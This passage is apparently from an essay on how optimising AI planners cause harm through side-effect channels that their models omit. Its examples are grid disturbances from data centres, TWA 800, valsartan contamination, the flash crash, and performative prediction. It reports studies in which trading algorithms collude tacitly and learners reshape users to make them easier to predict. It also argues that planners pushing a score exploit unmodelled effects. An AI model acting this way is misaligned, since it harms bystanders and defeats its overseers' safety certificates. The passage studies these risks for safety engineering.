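Ko and Zhu modelled these effects using parameters from published profiling studies, and they note that measurements from the newest data centres are not public. Most documented disturbances on real grids come instead from the power electronics between the chips and the grid.

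In Northern Virginia, a 14.7 Hz oscillation lasted nearly two hours and made the voltage flicker at three substations. The utility, Dominion, traced it to a single data-centre campus. The oscillation had begun shortly after a routine shutdown of four nearby hydroelectric units. Mughees and colleagues think it came from the campus's power supplies interacting with a weak stretch of grid, not from the computing itself. If the shutdown contributed by weakening the grid, an ordinary decision at the hydro plant helped destabilise equipment at a campus with which it had no agreement.

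The largest event so far came on 22 July 2026. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, reports that a mechanical failure disabled a transmission line in Northern Virginia and that the protection system cleared the fault normally. Data centres reacted to the disturbance by switching to backup power, which removed 2,970 MW of demand from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW.

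Power Magazine observed that each building's equipment had worked as intended. Every site would have satisfied a contract such as "the servers keep running through a voltage disturbance". What little damage there was was to the generators, and the second group of data centres disconnected because the first group had changed the voltage they shared.

When load disappears, the grid's frequency at first rises by about

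ΔP × f₀ / (2 × H × S) hertz per second,

where ΔP is the lost load, f₀ the normal frequency, S the capacity of the connected generators and H their inertia in seconds. Losing 2 GW from a 60 Hz grid with 30 GVA of generators and an H of 4 seconds gives 0.5 Hz per second. In a detailed simulation of this case, Mughees and colleagues got 0.46. The effect grows in proportion to the load and also gets worse as inertia falls, which happens when solar and wind plants replace conventional generators.

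In July 2026, PJM restored the balance within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. But the same area had lost about 1,500 MW in July 2024 and again in February 2025, so the net loss had more than doubled in two years.

### Heat between neighbours: TWA Flight 800

Heat, vibration and electromagnetic fields pass between parts because the parts are close together. Engineers usually divide a design by function, with one team designing the fuel system, another the air conditioning and another the electrics. The interfaces list the pipes and cables that join these systems, so two parts on either side of a metal wall may have no interface.

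On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded shortly after taking off from New York, killing all 230 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in the centre wing tank. *Boeing 747-100*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) account of the accident, reports that the flight did not need the centre tank, so the tank held only about 50 gallons of leftover fuel out of a capacity of 12,890. Two of the air-conditioning units below the tank had been running for about two and a half hours in warm weather.

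When investigators repeated the flight with a similar aircraft, they measured temperatures of up to 145 °F (63 °C) in the space above the fuel just before the aircraft began to taxi. The heat had evaporated some of the leftover fuel, and at the altitude of the explosion the mixture of vapour and air was close to ideal for ignition. The FAA calls the heat transfer from the air conditioning "unintended" and says most airliners have a similar layout.

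The designers had considered the tank's temperature. A federal rule from 1967 required manufacturers to keep every part of a fuel tank safely below the temperature at which the fuel ignites by itself. A tank at 145 °F is far below that, so the aircraft could satisfy the rule while its tank was full of explosive vapour. Temperature was a declared variable, but its limit covered only self-ignition, so how easily a spark could ignite the vapour remained a hidden variable.

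The designers relied on making every component in the tank "explosion proof" to guard against sparks. The fuel gauge's probes normally carry a few volts and had passed tests at several thousand. The NTSB could not establish what ignited the vapour, but it thought the most likely cause was a short circuit outside the tank that put a high voltage on the gauge's wires. The current could then have arced at a probe with a hidden fault, perhaps a sulphide deposit.

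That scenario also involves wires from different systems running side by side. Manufacturers put these wires in the same bundle and assumed that this could not lead to a catastrophic failure. After the accident, investigators found from inspections, tests and further accidents that the assumption was false. NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000) also includes electromagnetic coupling among the possible sources. In this process, a surge in one wire induces a voltage in a neighbouring wire without the two touching.

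The heat also affected the electrical analysis. Engineers can rule out a possible ignition source by showing that it releases too little energy to ignite the vapour. The vapour in the warm tank needed very little energy to ignite, so the investigators had to reopen the list and consider sources as weak as a static discharge. The ignition energy had, in effect, been treated as fixed, but running the air conditioning lowered it. This is a problem for any safety case that combines separate proofs for each component, because a single undeclared influence had reduced the safety margins of many components at once.

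The tank warms while the units run, but more slowly each hour as it nears the temperature of its surroundings. The amount of vapour rises faster than the temperature, because a fuel's vapour pressure climbs steeply with temperature. The size of the hazard therefore depends on the time spent at the gate and the fuel in the centre tank, both ordinary entries in a flight plan. An airline that avoids carrying fuel it doesn't need leaves less liquid in the tank to absorb the heat.

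The NTSB listed as contributing factors both the belief that excluding ignition sources was enough and the placement of heat sources under a tank with no means of limiting their effect. In 2001 the FAA ordered a new search for ignition sources across the commercial fleet, which turned up many more. Two more tank explosions followed. In 2005 the FAA proposed that aircraft with highly flammable tanks should have a way to reduce the flammability, such as adding nitrogen to displace oxygen, which protects the aircraft even if engineers have missed an ignition source.

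### A by-product nobody tested for: valsartan

A chemical product can itself be the channel. The process that makes it may create an unwanted substance, which then reaches the customer along with everything the contract describes.

The Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai made the active ingredient of valsartan, a drug for high blood pressure, in bulk. FDA's *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes what went wrong. In November 2011 the company approved a process change that introduced a solvent, whose name the FDA redacted. The company wanted to improve the process, increase yield and lower costs, and someone might give an AI planner similar objectives.

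The new process also produced N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen. The company later attributed this to a combination of three features of the process, including the solvent. The regulator complained that the company had approved the change without properly considering whether the solvent's breakdown products could form impurities that damage DNA, and without asking whether the new process needed new tests.

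A purity specification works like a contract between the chemical plant and the medicine maker. It sets a limit for each listed impurity, and a batch passes if it meets them all. The specification in this case did not include the concentration of NDMA in the delivered ingredient, and stricter limits on the listed impurities would not have made up for this omission. Upstream, the company's assessment of the process also left out the reactions that would have predicted NDMA, so the impurity was missing from both sides of the interface.

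Laboratories check for leftover solvents by chromatography, which separates a mixture so that each substance shows up as a peak on a chart. On 6 June 2018, more than six years after the change, a customer complained of a peak in this test that it could not identify, which turned out to be NDMA.

The European Medicines Agency was the first regulator to start a recall, in July 2018, and its American and Canadian counterparts followed (RAPS, *EMA/EDQM Find Major Deviations*). US inspectors visited the plant from 23 July to 3 August. The FDA blocked imports from it on 28 September and sent the warning letter on 29 November. The letter doesn't give concentrations, but the FDA's tests found significantly more NDMA in this company's valsartan than in other manufacturers'.

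Even then the company wrongly concluded that only the process with the new solvent was affected. The FDA tested batches from another of the company's valsartan processes, which did not use the solvent, and found NDMA there too. It criticised the company for not examining how contamination might spread through blended batches, recovered solvent, shared production lines and cleaning. The letter does not establish which of these routes, if any, carried the NDMA. But all of them involve shared resources, and an NDMA limit in the contract for one process would have left the other unchecked.

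In the simplest reaction between two substances, a by-product forms at a rate of k[A][B], where the brackets denote concentrations and k rises with temperature. Doubling both concentrations makes the by-product form four times as fast, and removing either substance stops it. Queueing delays stay small until the crew is nearly fully occupied, but a process change that introduces a missing ingredient can create a by-product from the first batch. The total harm then grows with the number of doses people take. Testing one batch for the by-product would be enough to reveal it.

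### What specialists already knew

None of this required exotic physics or chemistry. Most of the knowledge existed somewhere, though not in the descriptions that the teams exchanged.

Data centre operators have the missing information, because they choose the voltage at which their equipment disconnects from the grid and can see how their training jobs draw power. Grid engineers can measure the result at the point of connection. But when several sites share a stretch of grid, engineers generally can't tell which one is mainly responsible for an oscillation, according to Mughees and colleagues. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that NERC issued its most serious level of alert about computing loads in May 2026. The alert's accompanying documents include a questionnaire for collecting information from data centres, according to MRO's *Large Loads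 Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations*.

Binding rules will take longer. When PJM reviewed the July event, NERC's mandatory standards did not yet cover these loads. A first set is due by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect the requirements for staying connected through a disturbance until 2027. Texas is further ahead. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) describes a Texas rule that specifies which disturbances a large computing load must ride through and how it must reconnect afterwards, since thousands of megawatts returning at once would disturb the grid again.

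The valsartan case fits less well, because it is not clear that anyone knew about the NDMA before 2018. The company argued that predicting it would have gone beyond normal industry practice. The FDA rejected this as an excuse. It had charts from the company's 2012 validation batches for the new process, which show at least one unidentified peak where NDMA would be expected. The company told inspectors that it had taken such a peak for noise, so nobody had connected it to the solvent.

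In 1979 and 1980, Boeing studied fuel heating in the E-4B, a military version of the 747, because the US Air Force had found fuel in the centre tank above its permitted temperature. That limit protected the fuel pumps and was unrelated to explosions. According to the NTSB, Boeing identified the air-conditioning bay as the main source of heat, recommended insulation between the air-conditioning units and the tank, and drew up preliminary designs.

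Boeing's staff on the accident investigation learned of the study late, and the NTSB heard about it only in March 1999, from the Air Force. Boeing explained that the study concerned a military aircraft and did not focus on flammability. The company has since made its technical reports searchable by keyword. This would help an investigator who already suspects the air conditioning, but a designer who does not would still have to think of searching for it.

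## Economic and human channels: prices and people's responses

A plan for the reactor also requires buying feed. Running at 2 MW instead of 1 MW takes twice as much, and in the model of the feed market, the price is £100 a tonne. That was correct while the site bought its usual amount, just as 20 °C was correct for the cooling water. But the site is a large customer, so doubling its order raises the price for every other buyer of the chemical, such as a firm that makes water-purification tablets.

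Economists call a buyer or seller a price-taker if its own trades are too small to move the price. A domain model that treats prices as given assumes price-taking, which makes the price a frozen constant. For an ordinary good, a standard estimate of the error is

price rise ≈ extra demand / (e_S + e_D),

where the extra demand is a percentage of the market, e_S is the percentage by which sellers offer more when the price goes up by 1 per cent, and e_D is the percentage by which other buyers want less. If the site's extra orders are 5 per cent of the market, e_S is 0.3 and e_D is 0.2, the price rises by 10 per cent, to £110. If sellers and buyers adjusted five times as readily, it would rise by only 2 per cent. The site's own records can't tell its engineers which case they are in.

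### How far an order moves the price

The best measurements come from stock exchanges, where every trade leaves a record. Large investors usually split an order into many small ones, and on average the whole order moves the price by

I = c × σ × √(Q / V).

Here I is the fractional change in price, Q is the size of the whole order, V is a day's trading volume, σ is the stock's daily volatility (the typical size of its price change in a day), and c is a constant of around 1. Traders call this the square-root law.

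Kyle and Obizhaeva's *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2023) works through an order for 25% of a day's volume in a stock with 2% volatility. With the scaling constant c set to 1, the price moves by 2% × √0.25 = 1%. If the price follows the same curve while the order is being filled, the investor loses two-thirds of this 1% move on average, or about $200,000 on a $30m order.

Because of the square root, the effect shrinks slowly as orders get smaller. An order for 1 per cent of a day's volume is 25 times smaller than the one above, but it still moves the price by 0.2 per cent, a fifth as much. (For very small orders, researchers expect the effect to be proportional to size.)

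The evidence for the square-root law of price impact is unusually good for a social science. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They fitted the exponent separately for 2,299 datasets, each covering one stock over about four years, and got an average of 0.489. The same method also gave 0.489 on simulated prices with an exponent of exactly 0.5, so the shortfall from 0.5 comes from the method. The exponents varied between stocks by little more than chance would produce.

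The constant c is less certain. Sato and Kanazawa's average is 0.842 across stocks but 1.501 across individual traders. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, estimates 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after correcting for bias, but this covers only one stock, and Vasaikar had to infer which anonymous trades belonged to the same order. With these values of c, the order in the example would move the price by anything from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. The law also describes an average, but a verifier needs a bound, because a single order can move the price much more than the average.

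Trading without special information doesn't let a planner avoid the effect. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also uses Tokyo data, shows that the small orders inside a large one themselves follow a square-root law, and that their effect then fades in a regular way. The paper treats this as evidence that the law has a mechanical origin, which would mean that trading moves the price whatever the reason for the trade.

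Several planners together can also move prices as one large trader would. Kyle and Obizhaeva count trades by different parties as a single "bet" if they have the same motive. Suppose four copies of a planner each place the 25 per cent order on the same day. Together they trade a full day's volume and the price moves by 2 per cent, although each copy's model predicted 1 per cent.

### When harm through prices is a real loss

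If the tablet maker buys 1,000 tonnes of feed at £110 a tonne instead of £100, it loses £10,000 and the sellers gain the same amount. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect that reaches other people only through prices. Tibor Scitovsky's *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954) distinguished such effects from direct ones, like smoke from a chimney. In a textbook competitive economy, pecuniary externalities make some people richer and others poorer but waste nothing, because the feed goes to whoever will pay most for it. Scitovsky thought they mattered for investment, however, because a firm can't tell from today's prices what other firms are about to build.

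The textbook result requires perfect information and a market for every risk, conditions that no actual economy meets. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986) that without these conditions, price changes generally cause real losses, in the sense that suitable taxes could make some people better off and nobody worse off.

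A price can determine what someone is allowed to do. Suppose a firm owns shares worth £100m and has borrowed £80m against them, and its lender requires the debt to be no more than 80 per cent of the shares' value. Someone else's sale lowers the price by 1 per cent, so the firm's shares are now worth £99m and it can owe only £79.2m. To get back to 80 per cent, the firm has to sell £4m of shares and use the money to repay debt, which leaves £95m of shares and £76m of debt. A 1 per cent fall has forced it to sell about 4 per cent of its holding, and that sale lowers the price again for other firms with similar loans. If some of these firms go bankrupt, the disruption causes losses that no one else's gains offset.

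Even a pure transfer can violate a safety specification. The £10,000 is a transfer when everyone's money is added up, but a specification might require that no village goes without clean water. If the tablet maker has sold its output at a fixed price and has to stop production when feed reaches £110, the sellers' gain doesn't help the villages.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

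Investors were already nervous about European debt. In the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, the value of waiting buy orders had dropped from nearly $6bn in the early morning to $2.65bn. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1bn, to protect the shares it held. Its selling algorithm was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had needed more than five hours to sell the same number on an earlier occasion, when it used manual trading and several algorithms, some of which took account of price and time.

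High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began to resell them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. Such a loop can sustain itself even if nobody else trades. If every contract the algorithm sells changes hands k times within a minute, counting the first sale, the algorithm's next batch is 0.09 × k times as large as the last, so the batches grow when k is more than about 11.

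Shortly before the bottom, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The algorithm used trading volume as a measure of how much selling the market could absorb. Volume is a reasonable guide on most days, but it now came largely from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. By then buy orders had fallen to $58m, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped by another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

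At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

Meanwhile, the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers, much as the data centres in Northern Virginia disturbed their shared grid by protecting themselves. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

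### How much of the crash did the order cause?

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, defended the mutual-fund company, pointing out that the order made up 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. It added that more than half of the order was executed while the market was rising. The regulators' figures support this last point, since the algorithm had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

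But a share of volume means little when the same contracts keep changing hands. A better comparison is with investors who meant to hold their positions, whom the regulators call fundamental traders. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000, a gap of about 30,000. The algorithm sold 35,000, more than the whole gap. This doesn't prove that prices would have held without the algorithm, because the other traders were reacting to the falling price.

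Market-impact formulas don't explain the size of the fall, which was 5.12 per cent. With 2 per cent volatility, the square-root law gives a drop of about 0.2 per cent for this order. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, which predicts larger effects in very active markets, gives 0.61 per cent. They suggest that the speed of the selling, which their formula leaves out, made the fall worse. A modeller who dropped the price-taking assumption and used their formula would therefore still have predicted only about an eighth of the fall.

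US prosecutors later blamed the crash on Navinder Sarao, a London trader accused of placing large sell orders he never meant to carry out. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the E-mini's order book millisecond by millisecond and found it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash, but found that the regulators' account fitted the data. They also found that reports of some trades were increasingly delayed as prices fell, but could not tell whether the delays were a cause or a symptom. Researchers cannot rerun the day to test these explanations, and the trading algorithms are secret.

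Menkveld (2017) stresses the role of arbitrageurs, who buy in one market and immediately resell in another. They normally connect a large seller to buyers elsewhere, so when they withdraw, the seller has to rely on buyers in its own market. INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices on different exchanges diverged just before the crash, and that the first stocks to show such gaps were the first to crash.

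These explanations are compatible. In the previous year, two sales at least as large had each been completed within a single day without a crash like this one, so the order probably triggered the crash only because the market was fragile. This makes the plan hard to verify, because its safety depended on what thousands of other traders were about to do.

### AI agents in markets

Those other traders increasingly use software that learns. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several reinforcement-learning algorithms traded on private information. Without any agreement or communication, the algorithms learned to trade less heavily on what they knew than they would have in a competitive market. This kept their profits high, whereas competition would have eroded most of them.

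Dou and colleagues found two ways trading algorithms could come to collude. In some conditions, the algorithms learned to respond to unusual price movements with a burst of aggressive trading, which made it unprofitable for any of them to stop colluding. In others, an algorithm tried aggressive trading, lost money through bad luck and never tried it again. Every run would have satisfied a contract that forbade the algorithms to exchange messages, because the price was the only connection they needed.

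Software agents can also respond to features of an offer that a human modeller is unlikely to declare. Researchers led by Gagan Bansal at Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where some language-model agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The shopping agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A market model that lists only price and quality would predict these sales badly. Both studies are simulations, and real markets have participants who notice when they are being exploited.

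### The Lucas critique

People respond to more than prices. Suppose the cold store supplies 40 hospitals that each order 100 boxes of medicine a week, and it keeps 16,000 boxes, enough for four weeks. Orders have hardly varied for years, so a planner that wants to save electricity cuts the stock to 6,000 boxes. According to the demand model, this is safe because 6,000 boxes last a week and a half. But the hospitals ordered steadily because they knew the store was full. When they hear about the cut, each orders an extra week's supply as a precaution. The store receives orders for 8,000 boxes in one week and runs out.

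The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists were using relationships estimated from past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that these relationships reflected decisions people made under the old policies, based on the expectations those policies created. If a new policy changes those expectations, the relationships change too, so a model that fits past data perfectly may still fail to predict the policy's effects.

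The usual remedy is to model what people want and believe, and derive their behaviour from that. For the hospitals, the model would assume that pharmacists try to avoid running out and judge the risk by the size of the store's stock. It would predict the rush of orders if the modeller has the pharmacists' motives right and knows what they will hear.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical treatment of predictions that change what they predict. Let θ stand for the parameters of a predictive model and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss, or error, on a case z. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the cases come from a fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of the model θ. Perdomo and colleagues call D the distribution map. The model's performative risk is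 its average loss on the cases it brings about:

PR(θ) = E over z from D(θ) of ℓ(z; θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the cases that its deployment brings about, so retraining it on those cases would not change it.

One of the paper's examples, restated here for loans, shows that the two can differ. A bank has equal numbers of risky and safe applicants. It predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for the risky ones and 0.5 − θ for the safe ones, and charges more interest where the predicted rate is higher. Higher interest makes people more likely to default, so the true rates are 0.5 + (0.2 + 0.2θ) for the risky applicants and 0.5 − (0.2 + 0.2θ) for the safe ones.

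If the bank starts by treating everyone alike (θ = 0), 70 per cent of the risky applicants default. It trains a model on this record, predicts 70 per cent and raises their interest rates, and now 74 per cent default. It retrains, predicts 74 per cent, and 74.8 per cent default. The predictions settle at the stable model, θ = 0.25, which correctly predicts 75 per cent. The optimal model, θ = 1/3, predicts 83 per cent when the true rate is 77 per cent. But its average squared error is lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because overstating the risk pushes people closer to certain default, and more certain outcomes are easier to predict.

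A safety engineer would want neither model. The stable one accurately forecasts defaults that it partly causes, and the optimal one gains accuracy by causing more defaults among the risky applicants. Similarly, a retrained demand model could learn to predict the hospitals' rush of orders perfectly while the store still ran out.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove when repeated retraining settles down. The distribution map is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance moves the distribution by at most ε times that distance. (They measure distance between distributions by how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.) Suppose the loss is γ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ around its minimum, and β-smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most β. Then each round of retraining multiplies the distance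 between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If

ε < γ/β,

this factor is below 1 and retraining converges to a single stable model. At or above the limit, it can fail to converge at all.

Suppose an app forecasts whether a road will be jammed. If it forecasts a jam, drivers stay away, so the road is clear and the forecast is wrong. Retrained on that result, the app forecasts a clear road the next day, and all the drivers take it and cause a jam. If the app is always retrained on the previous day's result, its forecast alternates forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that sudden jumps like this are common in practice and an obstacle to proofs of convergence.

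The theory also assumes that the distribution map never changes, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same behaviour both times. But people remember what happened before, and this can change how they respond. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel where some parents collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, the number of late parents roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw lateness as something they could pay for. The number stayed high after the centres abolished the fine, even though the rules were then the same as at the start.

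### Auto-induced distributional shift

A learning system might also benefit from the changes it causes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a system's inputs that results from its own behaviour. If a news service scores a recommender on how well it predicts clicks, the recommender can improve its score by learning what its users like or by making its users easier to predict, for instance by driving moderate readers away. Such shifts aren't always bad. A good collision alarm, for example, leads people to avoid the collisions it predicts.

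Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there. They built a small test in which a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both zero on average. The intended answer is to predict zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes less variable in the next round. Such a prediction raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round and lowers it in the next by the variance removed, so the total error can fall.

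An ordinary learner gave the intended answer. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this addition, the learners often chose the prediction that made their future task easier, although the error measure was the same. In a simulated news service, it also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers then tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own influence. This worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

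A routine change in training was enough to alter whether the learner influenced its users, which is a problem for a verifier. Someone who had watched the first learner would have had good evidence that it left its users alone, but that evidence would not have applied to the second.

### Traffic and risk compensation

Navigation apps cause side effects through the way drivers respond to them. An app may send thousands of drivers down the same side road because it is faster. Lisa Foderaro's *Navigation Apps Are Turning Quiet Neighborhoods Into Traffic Nightmares*, in the *New York Times*, reports that by late 2017 the traffic had become so bad in Leonia, a New Jersey borough of about 9,000 people near the George Washington Bridge, that officials decided to close some 60 streets to outside drivers during rush hours. Each route may have been the fastest for the driver who took it, but travel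 time doesn't include the effect of the traffic on people who lived on the side roads.

A safety measure may lead people to take more risks because they feel safer, an idea called risk compensation. Suppose a device cuts a driver's risk of death by 40 per cent if nothing else changes, and drivers respond by driving 20 per cent more dangerously. Their risk is then 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 of what it was, a 28 per cent reduction. But pedestrians, whom the device doesn't protect, face 20 per cent more danger.

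Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American car-safety rules had not reduced total road deaths, because riskier driving had offset their benefits and shifted some of the deaths to pedestrians. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), found that seat belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant sign of more careless driving. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, however, found in a study of Munich taxis that cabs with anti-lock brakes were driven more aggressively and had about as many accidents as cabs without them.

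One plausible reason for the difference is that a driver can feel anti-lock brakes working on every wet road but notices a seat belt's benefit only in a crash. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that people cancel out safety improvements, but a modeller can't assume that they won't respond at all. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people might drive more aggressively around autonomous cars, which extends the idea from a driver's own car to somebody else's. They add that using powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, so safety engineers should assume conditions will shift.

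### Why these channels are harder than physical ones

Engineers can detect a heat leak without knowing where it is, because heat flows must balance. If a reactor gives off 2 MW and only 1.5 MW appears in its declared outputs, the other 0.5 MW must be leaving by another route. The money in a single trade also balances, but market value and trust aren't conserved. Aldrich and colleagues observe that hundreds of billions of dollars in share value vanished on 6 May 2010 and reappeared shortly afterwards. Nobody had received that money when prices fell, so an auditor adding up everyone's accounts would have found no leak.

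Distance also gives less protection against price effects than against physical ones. A new price reaches every buyer in the market at once, while the warm water from the reactor cools as it flows away.

People's responses also depend on what they believe about the plan. A false rumour that the cold store had cut its stock could cause the same rush of orders as a real cut. The certificate can also change behaviour. If the verifier announces that the store will stay below 8 °C, the staff may stop checking the thermometers by hand and miss a fault that spoils the medicines. The verifier would need a plan that remains safe after people have responded to the news that it is safe. Such a plan is a fixed point, like a performatively stable model, but here nobody knows the distribution map, which describes how people's behaviour changes with the plan and its certificate.

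A modeller can avoid predicting how people will respond by requiring a plan to be acceptable whatever they do, but few useful plans would pass that test. It is more practical to ask them, which is impossible with a physical system such as a cooling loop. The planner's operators can call the hospital pharmacists and ask what they would do if the stock fell to 6,000 boxes. Some pharmacists will predict their own behaviour wrongly, and the call will prompt others to start ordering immediately.

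## Why an optimizing planner comes to use undeclared channels

The shared cooling loop did no harm while the operators kept the reactor at or below 1 MW. A planner that looks for the most productive certified plan chooses to run it at 2 MW.

### The argument in five premises

A sceptic could say that this example is rigged. The general argument has five premises:

1. Many plans pass verification, so the planner decides which of them the site carries out.
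2. The planner chooses the plan with the highest score, or one close to it.
3. Neither the score nor the safety specification covers what a plan does through an undeclared channel.
4. Something that raises the score also makes the plan act more strongly through the channel.
5. The harm becomes serious somewhere within the range open to the planner.

If all five are true, the planner tends to choose a harmful plan, and a more thorough search makes this more likely.

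The first three are hard to dispute. People use planners to find high-scoring plans, a certificate that allowed only one plan would leave the planner nothing to choose between, and a score computed from a model that omits a channel can't penalize effects that pass through it. The last two depend on the case. For example, if the site scored plans by how much electricity they saved, the planner would run the reactor gently and the loop would never matter.

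The hidden effects of small changes may help about as often as they harm. But when a plan is far outside the normal range, its hidden effects are more likely to harm than help, because people have usually adapted their surroundings to the way things normally run, as the store's builders did when they chose a chiller for water at around 20 °C.

A higher score can go together with heavier use of a channel in four ways.

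| Route | Why the higher-scoring plan uses the channel more |
|---|---|
| Unpriced side effect | An action that raises the score also has a hidden effect, which costs nothing in the model |
| Displaced effect | A limit on a declared variable pushes the planner towards a hidden one |
| Selection through real-world feedback | The planner keeps whatever works in practice, and some plans work because of the channel |
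| Deliberate use | The planner knows about the channel and predicts that using it will pay |

### Unpriced side effects

Suppose each megawatt of load earns the site £500 an hour and the model treats cooling water as free. The best certified plan then runs at 2 MW. The medicines spoil above about 1.05 MW, so the planner's choice always spoils them, whereas a load picked at random between 0.5 and 2 MW would spoil them 63 per cent of the time. The planner would choose the same load if the store did not exist.

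Searching for the highest score also favours extreme settings. If the score is a weighted sum of the plan's settings and each setting has its own limits, the best plan puts every setting at one end of its range. Ten settings have 1,024 such combinations, and operators who keep to the middle of each range may never have tried any of them. The planner therefore chooses plans about which the site's records contain the least information.

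### Displaced effects

Suppose the reactor, running at 2 MW, can also shed heat through fans, and the loop takes whatever heat the fans leave. The fans remove 1.2 MW, so 0.8 MW goes into the loop, an amount the chiller can tolerate. After neighbours complain about the noise, the site adds a noise limit to its specification. The planner meets the limit by slowing the fans until they remove only 0.6 MW. The loop now takes 1.4 MW and the medicines spoil, even though nobody changed the planner's objective and the new certificate covers one more property than the old one.

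This happened because noise and warm water are substitutes, so reducing one increases the other. Limiting the load would have reduced both. A stricter specification always allows fewer plans, but it may exclude the harmless ones.

### A theorem about objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about incomplete objectives. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, and a person cares about all of them. A robot gets a score that depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. They make these assumptions:

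- The person's utility U is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.
- The robot's score is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes.
- The robot moves gradually through possible states and eventually brings its score to the highest possible value, or as close as one likes. If there is no highest value, the score grows without limit.

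The first theorem is that if the state settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose an omitted attribute settled above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the robot could use to raise an attribute that counts toward the score. So the score was not yet at its highest, which contradicts the last assumption.

The second theorem gives the condition under which the lowest value is intolerable. For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the state remains possible and its utility stays at or above u. If and only if this condition holds, the person is guaranteed to end up with utility of u or less for any incomplete score and any u, however low, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

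It fails, for example, if there are two attributes and both U and C are their sum. The robot can then trade one attribute for the other forever without making the person worse off. If returns diminish, so that each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it takes, then under some further technical conditions the sets are compact and this endless trade is impossible.

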